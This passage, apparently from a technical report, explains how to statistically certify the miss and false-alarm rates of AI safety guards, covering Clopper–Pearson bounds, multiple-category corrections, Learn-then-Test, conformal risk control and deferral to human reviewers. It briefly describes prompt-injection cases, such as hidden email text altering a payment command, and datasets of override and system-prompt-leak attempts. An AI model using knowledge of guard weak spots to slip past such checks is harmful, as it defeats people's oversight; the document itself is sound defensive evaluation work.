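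A tester who has a random sample of the product's own traffic can avoid the assumption by using the sampling weights from the previous section in the ECE formula. The result describes that traffic directly, but it will be imprecise for rare categories.

The ECE can also look far too good. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. The guard gives 200 messages an average score of 0.90, and 90 of those are harmful. It gives the other 9,800 an average of 0.001, and 10 of those are harmful. The ECE is only 0.009, because nearly all the messages are benign and have scores near zero. Among the 200 high-scoring messages, however, the calibration gap is 0.45, because the average score is 0.90 but only 45% are harmful. For traffic samples, a certificate should therefore report the calibration gap among flagged items separately.

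## How many examples a category needs

In a small category, a guard's miss rate is as hard to measure as its calibration. If a guard misses none of 60 self-harm items, its true miss rate could be zero or as high as 4%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, a standard calculation from 1934, gives the highest miss rate compatible with a test result. Testers can also use it to work out in advance how many items a category needs.

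Applying the bound to every category of a guard's policy at once is a proposal. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to limit the miss rate of general-purpose LLMs that act as guards. It sets one limit for all attacks together and leaves policies with several categories as an open problem.

### From a count of misses to an upper bound

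Suppose a guard misses 2 of 100 harmful items. The observed miss rate is 2%, but a worse guard could have had a lucky test. If the true miss rate is u and the items are independent, the chance of exactly i misses in n items is C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding the chances of 0, 1 and 2 misses shows how lucky the guard would have to be:

| Supposed true miss rate | Chance of 2 or fewer misses in 100 |
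|---|---|
| 4% | 23% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 6.2% | 5% |
| 8% | 1% |

The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which here is 6.2%. In general, for k misses in n items and an allowed error of γ, the bound is the value of u that solves

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summed from i = 0 to k

The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(1 − γ, k + 1, n − k) computes this bound. A 95% confidence level means that, over many tests, the bound will be lower than the true miss rate at most 5% of the time.

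With no misses, the equation shrinks to (1 − u)ⁿ = γ. The number of items needed to show that the miss rate is at most L is therefore

n ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − L)

For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 harmful items. A limit of 1% requires 299. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 items for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items in total, so most individual categories have too few items to establish very low limits.

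Each miss raises the number of items a tester needs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 items with no misses, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents trained by trial and error, gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 for 90% confidence. If the observed error rate stays the same, adding items lowers the upper bound slowly. In a table of 90% bounds in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), 5 errors in 50 items give a bound of 17.8%, 10 in 100 give 15.0%, and 20 in 200 give 13.3%.

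The bootstrap is a poor substitute here. If a guard misses none of 60 items, every resample also contains no misses, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident, and advises against them for fewer than 100 items. For a single proportion, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. It is usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, but its error rate can exceed the stated level for some true rates. The Clopper–Pearson error rate never exceeds that level if the method's assumptions hold, so Clopper–Pearson is safer for a certificate.

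The main assumption is that the items are independent draws from the content the certificate describes. Reworded versions of one prompt are not independent. Kaur estimates the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 400 items provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting the smaller number into the Clopper–Pearson formula and recommends a model that includes the correlation. A simpler approach is to draw one item at random from each group.

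Repeated runs don't add items either. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The sample is 328 prompts, not 1,640 independent responses. Running a guard five times on 60 self-harm items still gives a support of 60.

The formula also gives every item equal weight. If the tester oversampled traffic by risk score, the formula can bound the miss rate within each risk group, but it doesn't apply directly to the weighted average across groups. It accounts only for sampling error, so labelling errors can make the true miss rate higher than the bound.

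### Correcting for many categories

A 5% chance of error is tolerable for one category, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of categories. Suppose a guard's true miss rate is just over the limit in each of 14 categories. If the tester checks each category at 95% confidence and the results are independent, the chance of wrongly passing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the total allowed error by the number of categories. With 14 categories and a total of 5%, each gets 0.36%. The chance of any false pass is then at most 5%, even if the results are correlated. The cost is more items in each category:

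| Categories sharing a 5% error | Items for a 5% limit, no misses | Items for a 1% limit, no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 14 | 110 | 561 |

The number of items needed per category less than doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. Each category needs its own items, so the total grows much faster, from 59 to 1,540 for the 5% limit.

The tester has to fix the list of categories before scoring the certification set. If the tester drops the failed categories afterwards and corrects only for the rest, the correction will be too small to control the risk of a false pass. Each additional threshold tried on the same items also adds a chance of a false pass, so a threshold search needs its own correction.

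### Four categories, four different results

Suppose a certificate covers four categories, with a miss-rate limit of 5% and a total error probability of 5% split equally, so each category is allowed 1.25%. For each category, the tester computes an upper and a lower bound on the true miss rate, both at 98.75% confidence. The upper bound is the true rate at which the chance of seeing at most the observed number of misses is 1.25%, and the lower bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing at least that number is 1.25%.

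| Category | Misses / items | Observed | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% | Certified |
| Hate | 14 / 400 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 6.2% | Not certified |
| Self-harm | 0 / 60 | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | Too little evidence |
| Harassment | 20 / 200 | 10.0% | 5.8% | 15.8% | Exceeds the limit |

The weapons category passes because the upper bound on its miss rate is below 5%. A guard with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 8 or fewer of 400 items only 0.17% of the time.

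The hate category fails even though its observed miss rate is well under the limit. A guard with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 14 or fewer items about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out. With 400 items, a category can have up to 10 misses and still pass. Failing doesn't show that the guard is bad at detecting hate, since its true miss rate could easily be 3%.

Self-harm has the best observed rate, but it can't pass with only 60 items. With an allowed error of 1.25%, even a perfect result needs 86 items. Harassment has fewer items than hate but a clearer result, because its lower bound is above 5%.

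Using both bounds still keeps the total chance of a wrong result to at most 5%, because only one kind of mistake is possible in each category. If the category's true miss rate is above the limit, the mistake would be to certify it, and if the rate is within the limit, the mistake would be to report that it exceeds the limit. Either has a chance of at most 1.25% in each category.

The correction is needed because the publisher of a certificate can't know which row each reader will use, and many readers will look for the rows that passed. A deployer who chose self-harm before seeing any results doesn't need the correction and can compute the uncorrected bound from the counts. For 0 misses in 60, the uncorrected 95% upper bound is 4.9%, which is under the limit.

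The tester could also divide the 5% unequally. Self-harm would pass with an allowed error of 4.6%, but that would leave only 0.13% for each of the other three categories, and weapons would fail. The tester has to choose any unequal division before seeing the results, or they could give most of the error to whichever category needed it to pass.

### Benign items need their own count

The tester measures false alarms separately, using the same formula on benign items. Suppose the false-alarm limit is 2% in each category and the allowed error is again 1.25%. If the guard flags 1 of 100 benign items that resemble weapons requests, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 6.2%, which fails. If it flags 10 of 1,000, the observed rate is the same but the bound is 1.96%, which just passes. False-alarm limits usually have to be lower than miss-rate limits because there is much more benign traffic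 than harmful traffic, so the benign sets often have to be larger too. Ordinary benign messages are easy to find, but near-misses for each category are expensive because people usually have to write them.

Certifying both rates in four categories means making eight claims. In a similar case, *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), on the checks a model must pass before release, computes two bounds for each check and divides the total error by twice the number of checks. The same division here gives 0.625% per claim. The minimum for a perfect result on harmful items rises from 86 to 99, and the bound for 10 false alarms in 1,000 rises to 2.1%, so that result no longer passes. The tester could instead allow 5% for each kind of error, but the chance of at least one wrong claim would then be as high as 10%.

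### The chance of getting a certificate at all

The minimum counts assume that a guard misses nothing, and few guards will achieve that. A guard with a true miss rate of 2%, well under the 5% limit, has only an 18% chance of classifying 86 items without a miss. With 400 items, it has about an 82% chance of missing no more than the 10 allowed.

In *Available Guardrails*, published in September 2026, Priye, Wang and colleagues call this chance availability, and compute it for each group that a deployer wants to report on. Their method has two steps:

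1. Find the largest number of errors that would still pass, given the number of examples, the limit and the allowed error.
2. Compute the chance that a system with a given true error rate makes no more errors than that.

In 432 simulated settings, the predicted chances differed from the simulated pass rates by an average of less than 0.1 percentage points.

In the main example, the limit is 10%, the true error is 5%, the total allowed error is 5%, and the target chance of passing is 80%. One group needs 179 examples, five groups need 287 each, fifty need 450 each, and five hundred need 600 each. With fifty groups, raising the true error from 5% to 9% raises the number of examples needed per group from 450 to 13,407. The gap between the true error and the limit therefore matters far more than the number of groups.

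The same calculation explains the result for hate. If the guard's true miss rate is 3.5%, a 400-item test had only a 17% chance of certifying it. The tester would need about 1,800 items for an 80% chance. Detecting a difference between two guards can take even more items. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in a harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

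Priye and colleagues applied their method to content moderation with a simple word-based classifier and Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. They sorted the comments that the classifier would block by the kind of toxicity it predicted, then certified the precision of those blocks in one to five groups, with a total error of 10%. This table gives the share of proposed blocks that they could certify, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

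| Groups | Precision of at least 70% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 5 | 100% | 91% | 85% |

Reporting in five groups instead of one caused no loss at the lowest target and a 12-point loss at the highest. This is encouraging, but the evaluation data had up to 8,000 comments for only five groups, and a guard with 14 categories will often have much less data.

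These certificates cover precision but not the miss rate, because the calculation excluded toxic comments that the classifier passed. If a classifier faces 10,000 toxic comments, proposes 100 blocks, and is right about 98 of them, its precision is 98% but its miss rate is 99%. Precision would also be lower in most products, where toxic comments are rarer than in the source pool, which was 48.1% toxic. A block counted as correct if the comment was toxic in any way, even if the classifier had named the wrong kind. The method also works for miss rates if the tester counts misses among harmful items instead of errors among blocks.

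Jawad and colleagues had the same difficulty with guards. One of their two methods generates 20 candidate prompts for a general-purpose LLM and searches for one whose miss rate it can certify. In 4 of 12 prompt-injection tests it found none and returned nothing, as it should when there is too little evidence or no candidate is good enough.

### What to do about a thin category

**Collecting more items** is the only way to certify the self-harm category itself without further assumptions. In the earlier traffic example, a random sample of 10,000 messages contained five self-harm items, so finding another 26 by random sampling to reach the minimum of 86 would take about 52,000 labels. Oversampling self-harm items or writing new ones would take far fewer.

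Before looking at the results, the tester also has to decide when to stop testing. *The Price of Correlated Tests* warns that rechecking an ordinary bound as data accumulate breaks its guarantee. Suppose a guard's true miss rate is 5%, the failure threshold. It has a 1.2% chance of passing with no misses in 86 items. If the tester responds to a single miss by extending the test to 125 items, where one miss is allowed, the total chance of passing rises to 2.0%, above the 1.25% limit. Extending the self-harm test from 60 items to a fixed 86 is safe, because the guard could not have passed on the first 60 items whatever the result. For further extensions, the tester can divide the allowed error between the planned checks.

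Language models can make labeling cheaper. Arawjo describes prediction-powered inference, in which a model scores every item, people score a random sample, and the difference between their scores and the model's is used to correct the model's bias. If the squared correlation between the model's scores and people's is 0.4, the combination is about as precise as 1.5 times as many human labels. The method works best for averages over many items. With 60 self-harm items and no misses, there would be very little data for estimating the model's mistakes.

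Merging self-harm with weapons gives one category with 8 misses in 460 items. With three categories left, each is allowed a 1.67% error probability, and the merged category's upper bound is 3.6%. It passes without new labels, but the result gives almost no information about self-harm, which supplies only 13% of the items. If the guard had missed 5 of the 60 self-harm items (8.3%), the merged category would still have passed, with an upper bound of 4.96%.

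Even if the true merged miss rate in this mix is 5%, the rate could be 25% for self-harm and 2% for weapons. A deployer whose traffic is mostly self-harm content would then see a miss rate far above the limit. A thin category often has few examples because the harm is rare or the material is hard to obtain. Some of the most serious harms are rare, so merging tends to hide the miss rates of the categories where a miss matters most.

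Choosing merges by statistical convenience makes this worse. Priye and colleagues wrote a program to find the groupings that certify the most traffic. Given the true error rates, it certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple grouping with roughly equal numbers of examples. With estimated rates, the average gain fell to 0.5 points. Choosing between candidate groupings on separate data raised the gain to 6.0 points, but this was only 2.1 points more than random groupings achieved.

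They also tested requests to a conversational assistant, grouped into 18 named scenarios. Forbidding merges across scenarios cut the certified share by 17 to 25 points, but they still recommend keeping boundaries that matter for fairness or law. For a guard, merging two categories makes sense when their definitions are nearly the same and the product treats them identically. The tester decides whether to merge them before scoring.

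A tester can arrange categories in a hierarchy and certify a parent category when one under it has too few items. For example, self-harm and weapons could both go under "physical harm". Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for models that may decline to answer, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. It starts with the threshold for the most specific group and falls back to broader groups.

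On multiple-choice science questions grouped by difficulty, two of the three models stayed within the 10% error limit in all 500 random trials, whereas with a single threshold for all questions they exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials. But the share of questions they answered was also lower than with the single threshold, falling from 85% to 48% for one model and from 70% to 48% for the other. A guard has to judge every message, so a comparable scheme would probably send many more messages to human reviewers.

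In a certificate, a hierarchy is less misleading than merging because it still shows the self-harm row as uncertified. But a pass for the parent category establishes nothing about self-harm, and every parent adds a claim. Four categories, two parents and an overall figure make seven claims, which raises the minimum for a perfect result from 86 to 97 items.

**A mixed model can improve estimates for categories with few examples.** It assumes that the miss rates of different categories come from a common distribution, and uses the well-measured categories to inform the estimates for the rest. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes this effect, known as partial pooling. The less data a group has, the more the model pulls its estimate towards the shared average.

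A simplified version treats the other categories as if they supplied 100 extra self-harm items with 5 misses. The estimate for 0 misses in 60 then becomes 5/160, or 3.1%. If the guard had missed 6 of the 60, the estimate would be 11/160, or 6.9%, instead of the observed 10%. Borrowing from the other categories would make a bad category look better because the tester had little data on it.

In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation. In the guide, NIST applies mixed models to the results of 22 LLMs on three benchmarks and finds that they often give narrower intervals than simpler methods, but need more assumptions, some of which a tester can check. Catch rates varied widely between categories in the comparison of guards by Harsh and colleagues, so the assumption that categories resemble one another looks doubtful for guards. A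 modelled estimate is useful for planning the next test, but a certified limit shouldn't depend on it.

**Reporting no result** requires nothing more from the tester, but it leaves the deployer without an assurance that the product may need. It could also tempt a developer to keep too few examples in a weak category, since "too little evidence" looks better than a failure. Publishing the count and the bound reduces both problems. For example, 0 misses in 60 examples, with an upper bound of 7.0%, doesn't meet a 5% limit but would satisfy a deployer who can accept 10%.

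### A minimum count or a rule based on width

Some tools withhold results below a fixed number of items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15, and Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30. A fixed minimum is easy to understand and to check before labelling begins, but it doesn't change with the limit, the number of categories or the number of misses. With 15 items and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 18%.

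In Salem and colleagues' science test, a group with their minimum of 30 examples cannot pass. Their error limit is 10% and their total allowed error is 5%. A single group would need 29 examples without an error, but the science test has five groups, counting the overall one. Splitting the 5% equally leaves 1% for each, so each needs at least 44 examples.

A tester could instead use a rule based on width, such as reporting a miss rate only if the upper bound is at most 5 points above the observed rate. In the four-category example, the gaps are 2.2 points for weapons, 2.7 for hate, 5.8 for harassment and 7.0 for self-harm. The rule would correctly withhold the self-harm rate, but it would also withhold the rate for harassment, where the guard clearly fails. Testers should therefore use it only to decide whether an estimate is precise enough to quote, and compare the bounds with the limit to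 decide whether a category passes. Collecting items until the gap is narrow enough would also bring back the stopping problem.

A tester can calculate a simple fixed minimum from the certificate's terms. With four categories and a 5% limit, the minimum is 86 harmful items per category, and a category that can't reach it gets no pass-or-fail test. For the others, the tester estimates the miss rate from the tuning set and chooses enough items for, say, an 80% chance of passing. If the estimated miss rate is 2%, 400 items are enough, but at 4.5% the test would need many thousands, and the money would probably be better spent improving the guard.

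## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error limit

In the examples so far, the guard's thresholds were already set. In practice someone has to choose them, and a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of items will usually do slightly worse on new ones.

Suppose a category has 400 harmful items and a miss-rate limit of 5%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, so the tester might raise it until the guard misses 20 of the 400 items, an observed miss rate of 5%. If the tester repeated this with many fresh samples of 400, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold would exceed 5% in 56% of them.

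The simplest remedy is to choose a threshold on the tuning set and test only that threshold on the certification set. The upper bound from the previous section then applies unchanged. But if the threshold fails, the tester has nothing to certify, and testing another on the same items raises the chance that the guard passes by luck.

### Learn-then-Test

A procedure called Learn-then-Test lets the tester try many thresholds on the certification set and still limit the chance of a false pass. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a claim to test:

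1. List the candidate thresholds before scoring the certification set. The tuning set can help to choose them.
2. For each candidate, compute a p-value, which is the chance that a guard with a miss rate exactly at the limit would miss as few items as this one did, or fewer.
3. Apply a rule that keeps the chance of passing any bad threshold within the allowed error.
4. Choose any threshold that passed. If none did, certify none.

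The p-value comes from the same sum as the Clopper–Pearson bound, so a p-value of at most 5% means the same as a 95% upper bound at or below the limit. Here are five candidates for the category above, with 1,000 benign items to measure false alarms:

| Threshold | Misses in 400 | p-value for a 5% limit | False alarms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.001% | 90 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 0.06% | 55 |
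| 0.50 | 11 | 1.9% | 30 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 15% | 18 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 85% | 9 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error of 5% by five, so a threshold needs a p-value of 1% or less to pass. Only 0.30 and 0.40 pass, and the tester would choose 0.40, which has a false-alarm rate of 5.5%.

Fixed-sequence testing does better here. The tester starts with the safest threshold, 0.30, tests each one in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Thresholds 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 pass and 0.60 fails, so the tester chooses 0.50, which has a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The tester doesn't need to divide the 5% among the thresholds, because certifying any bad threshold requires first passing the lowest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The tester has to fix the order without looking at the certification set. For a miss rate, the order runs from the lowest threshold to the highest,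 since raising the threshold can only add misses.

The guarantee covers only the miss rate. Among the thresholds that pass, the highest always has the fewest false alarms, so the tester can choose it without looking at the benign items and then use those items to compute an ordinary upper bound on the false-alarm rate. For 30 false alarms in 1,000 benign items, the 95% upper bound is about 4%.

### The average error and the error of one threshold

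Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee and allows a higher threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for a miss-rate limit of L and k misses in n harmful items, amounts to taking the highest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ L

With 400 items and a limit of 5%, this method allows 19 misses, because 20/401 is just under 5%. The guarantee applies to the average across many testers. If each drew their own 400 items, set a threshold this way and applied it to one new harmful message, at most 5% of those messages would get through. Some individual thresholds would still miss more than 5% of harmful messages.

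The difference is large for the 400-item category, assuming that no two items have the same score:

| Rule | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 20 | 5.2% | 56% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 5.0% | 47% |
| Learn-then-Test, fixed sequence | 12 | 3.2% | 4% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this spread in an experiment on marking tumours in medical images. They set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, which means many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

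A certificate describes one threshold, so it needs the stronger guarantee. A guarantee on the average would be more relevant to a company that resets its thresholds every week and cares about the total over a year. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and typically more labelled items. With no misses, conformal risk control, which limits the average miss rate, can meet a 5% limit with 19 items, while a 95% upper bound needs 59. But a threshold set on 19 items has a 38% chance of a true miss rate above 5%.

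Conformal risk control also requires an error that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The miss rate meets this requirement, but the share of flags that are wrong can rise or fall, and the standard rule can fail badly for such errors. Learn-then-Test doesn't have this requirement and can handle several settings at once. To check medical summaries, *CARE* (2026) uses conformal risk control for a single threshold that limits invented content and Learn-then-Test for a pair of settings that limits omissions.

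Whichever method the tester uses, the limit has to apply to the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that the guard passes. *CORA* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, instead limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. A guard certified that way could be useless where harm is rare. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a guard that passes everything meets a 1% limit, because harmful passed messages make up only 0.5% of traffic.

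### One limit for everything or one for each category

Like merging categories, an overall limit can hide a failing category. A limit of L on the miss rate across all harmful items guarantees only a limit of L/s for a category that makes up a share s of those items. If self-harm made up 5% of harmful items, a guard could miss every self-harm item and still meet an overall limit of 5%.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (*Beyond Aggregate Risk*, 2026) measured this effect in tool calls, the structured commands that AI agents send to other software. For example, hidden text in an email could change one field of a payment command against the user's wishes. A changed recipient does more damage than a changed message, so the researchers gave each field a role, such as target, credential or content. They then compared one limit for whole calls with a separate limit and threshold for each role.

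On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, an overall limit of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of target fields. Separate thresholds let through none on the same test, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the violation rate across all fields was only 2.9% with one overall limit of 10%, but every attacked target field got through.

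Averaged over six models, the separate thresholds blocked or altered 31% of harmless fields, compared with 16% for the overall limit. When the software rejected every flagged call, agents completed 10% of their tasks with separate thresholds, 27% with the overall limit and 35% with no defence. Rare roles also had too few examples to support a low limit. No split of the data had more than 22 credential fields for setting a threshold, and with 22 the smallest limit that conformal risk control can support is 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues wanted 1%, so they pooled credentials with two other high-risk roles and stated that the certificate applies to the pool and not to credentials alone.

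Their method doesn't transfer directly to guards. Software can usually identify a field's role from its name, but nobody knows a message's category of harm before the guard scores it. Separate thresholds therefore require a guard that returns a separate score for each category. The software flags a message if any score reaches its threshold. This never adds misses and may prevent some, because a self-harm message that scores below the self-harm threshold may still reach the threshold for another category. But false alarms add up. If each of 14 categories flags 0.5% of benign messages, the guard could flag up to 7% of them in total.

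For a guard with only one score, the tester can look for a threshold that meets the limit in every category. Learn-then-Test gives each threshold the largest of its categories' p-values. The tester doesn't need to correct further for the number of categories, because the only claim is that this threshold meets all the limits. With a fixed sequence, each category then needs at least 59 harmful items for a 5% limit, compared with 86 when the tester certifies four categories separately. The drawback is that the category hardest to detect sets the threshold for all of them. If weapons requests would meet their limit at 0.60 but self-harm needs 0.30, both categories get the false alarms that come with 0.30. One category with too few items can also prevent the whole guard from passing.

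### When no threshold meets both limits

Suppose the deployer in the five-threshold example also wants a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. Only the 0.70 threshold passes the same test on the benign items, with 9 false alarms in 1,000 and a p-value of 0.5%. The miss-rate test passes only thresholds up to 0.50, so no threshold passes both tests and Learn-then-Test certifies none.

A suitable threshold may still exist. At 0.60, the observed miss rate (3.75%) and false-alarm rate (1.8%) are both within their limits, but there are too few test items to support choosing that threshold. If those were the true rates, the tester would need roughly 1,700 harmful items and 29,000 benign ones for an 80% chance of passing each test. If no threshold had kept both observed rates within their limits, more items probably wouldn't have helped, and the deployer would have needed a better guard or a looser limit.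 Relaxing a limit after seeing the results is a new search on the same items, so the deployer should decide beforehand which limit matters more.

### Sending uncertain items to reviewers

Another option is deferral, in which the guard decides the clear cases and people review the rest. In the example, the software could pass everything scoring below 0.50, block everything at 0.70 or above, and send the items in between to reviewers. With the 5% allowed error split equally between the two claims, both thresholds still pass their tests. The guard then meets the 5% limit on harmful items it passes without review and the 2% limit on benign items it blocks without review.

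This takes reviewers' time. In the product with a million messages, of which 0.5% are harmful, they would receive about 160 harmful messages and 20,900 benign ones. With about 130 benign messages for every harmful one, they may well miss some of the harmful ones. If they missed 10% of them, the overall miss rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

There is a minimum amount of deferral that no method can avoid. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a system that is wrong on a share μ of all items and wants to be wrong on at most a share L of those it decides itself. Even if it deferred only its mistakes, it would have to defer at least

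(μ − L) / (1 − L)

Real guards need to defer far more cases, because their confidence only partly separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that deferring the least confident half of cases cut the error of ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images, from 17.2% to 5.5%. By Kotte's formula, a guard whose confidence perfectly separated right verdicts from wrong ones could have reached 5.5% by deferring 12% of cases. Deferral worked better on text, where the error fell to 4.1%, than on images, where it fell to 8.4%.

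A confidence threshold chosen on one kind of content can send far more work to reviewers than planned when used on another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in formats such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. They trained one version with a penalty that was heavier for overconfidence than for underconfidence, and another without it. For each version, they chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of the development items itself, then used that threshold on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

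| Benchmark | Decided by the guard, with penalty | Without penalty | F1 on decided items, with penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 34% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 41% | 0.82 | 0.85 |

A company that had hired reviewers for 20% of its traffic would have had 22–27% sent to them with the penalty and 58–66% without it. The version without the penalty has higher F1 scores, but it decided only the easiest items itself. Pham and colleagues don't compare the two at the same amount of deferral, so their results don't show which is more accurate for a given number of reviewers. Their threshold also has no statistical guarantee. A tester could add one with Learn-then-Test by computing the error only among the items that the guard decides. That error can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so the ordinary form of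 conformal risk control would not be suitable.

### Guards without a usable score

All of these methods need scores that are spread out. The reasoning guard that was compared with ResponseGuard had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-alarm rate was capped at 1%.

Suppose 5% of benign items get a score of exactly one. Any threshold up to one then flags at least 5% of benign items, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so the tester can only keep the false-positive rate under 1% by flagging nothing. Deferring uncertain items doesn't help either, because the guard assigns nearly all its verdicts the same confidence.

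ResponseGuard gives its score in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. Its scores are spread across the range and fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%. Its average F1 on a standard benchmark was close to the reasoning guard's, at 77.3% against 76.6% on responses and 75.9% against 78.7% on prompts. The paper doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

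Some guards return no score. Jawad and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface has no setting for returning word probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A deployer who uses such a model as a guard can still change its system prompt, so the paper's two methods certify a prompt instead of a threshold.

The simpler method, CPS, applies Learn-then-Test with prompts as the candidates. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts from training items. The tester runs each prompt on a separate certification set, computes an upper bound on its miss rate, and keeps it if the bound is within the limit. The total allowed error of 10% is split equally across the 20 prompts, giving 0.5% each. Fixed-sequence testing would be hard to use because prompts have no natural order from cautious to permissive.

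Among the prompts that pass, CPS chooses the one that flags the fewest benign certification items. Luck can affect that choice. For the largest test, which had 897 benign items, the theory guarantees only that the chosen prompt's false-alarm rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's, with a further 10% allowed error.

CPS returns nothing if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. The second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds in response to the test results. In each round, a language model can revise a certified prompt so that it passes more benign items and an uncertified one so that it catches more attacks. The model sees examples only from the training set.

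Normally this would ruin the guarantee, because each result from the certification set would steer the search towards prompts that happen to suit those items. CRISP limits what the search can learn with a procedure called Guess-and-Check:

1. It computes a bound on the prompt's miss rate from the training items. If that bound is over the limit, it rejects the prompt without using the certification set.
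2. Otherwise it computes a bound from the harmful certification items. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, it reports only the training bound, so the search learns nothing except that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it reports a rounded figure from the certification set and counts the failure against a budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

The allowed error for each check shrinks as checks and failures accumulate, which keeps the total at 10%. The benign certification items stay unused until the final choice.

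Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside text such as emails, and Deepset contains direct attempts to override a system's instructions. The other two contain chatbot answers that may reveal a confidential system prompt or private personal data. The researchers put 60% of each dataset in the certification set and 20% in a final test set. The table gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate, on the final test set with gpt-5.4-mini as the guard.

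| Dataset | Miss-rate limit | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | None certified | 1%, 22% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17%, 14% | 18%, 11% |
| Deepset | 10% | None certified | 4%, 6% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| System-prompt leaks | 30% | 21%, 22% | 8%, 40% |
| Personal data | 30% | 15%, 3% | 22%, 4% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. The unimproved starting prompt missed 38% of the attacks in BIPIA and 52% of the personal-data leaks. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA test on 50 random splits with an older model, gpt-4o-mini. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits at a 20% limit and in all 50 at a 30% limit, and none of those prompts exceeded its limit on the final test. Their average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is quite conservative.

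That caution causes false alarms. At the 10% limit on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt flagged 22% of benign items. At that rate, it would flag about 219,000 of the 995,000 benign messages in the earlier example. The limits are also much looser than the 5% used in this report's examples. With these methods, a guard without a score can have a guaranteed miss rate, but the guarantee applies only to one exact prompt.

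### The assumption behind every guarantee

Every guarantee in this section assumes that future items resemble the sampled ones. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the certification and future items together is equally likely. Learn-then-Test, as used here, requires the slightly stronger condition that all the items are drawn independently from the same source. A random sample of a product's traffic roughly meets both conditions as long as the traffic doesn't change. If a tester writes the items instead, the limit holds only for messages like those the tester would write.

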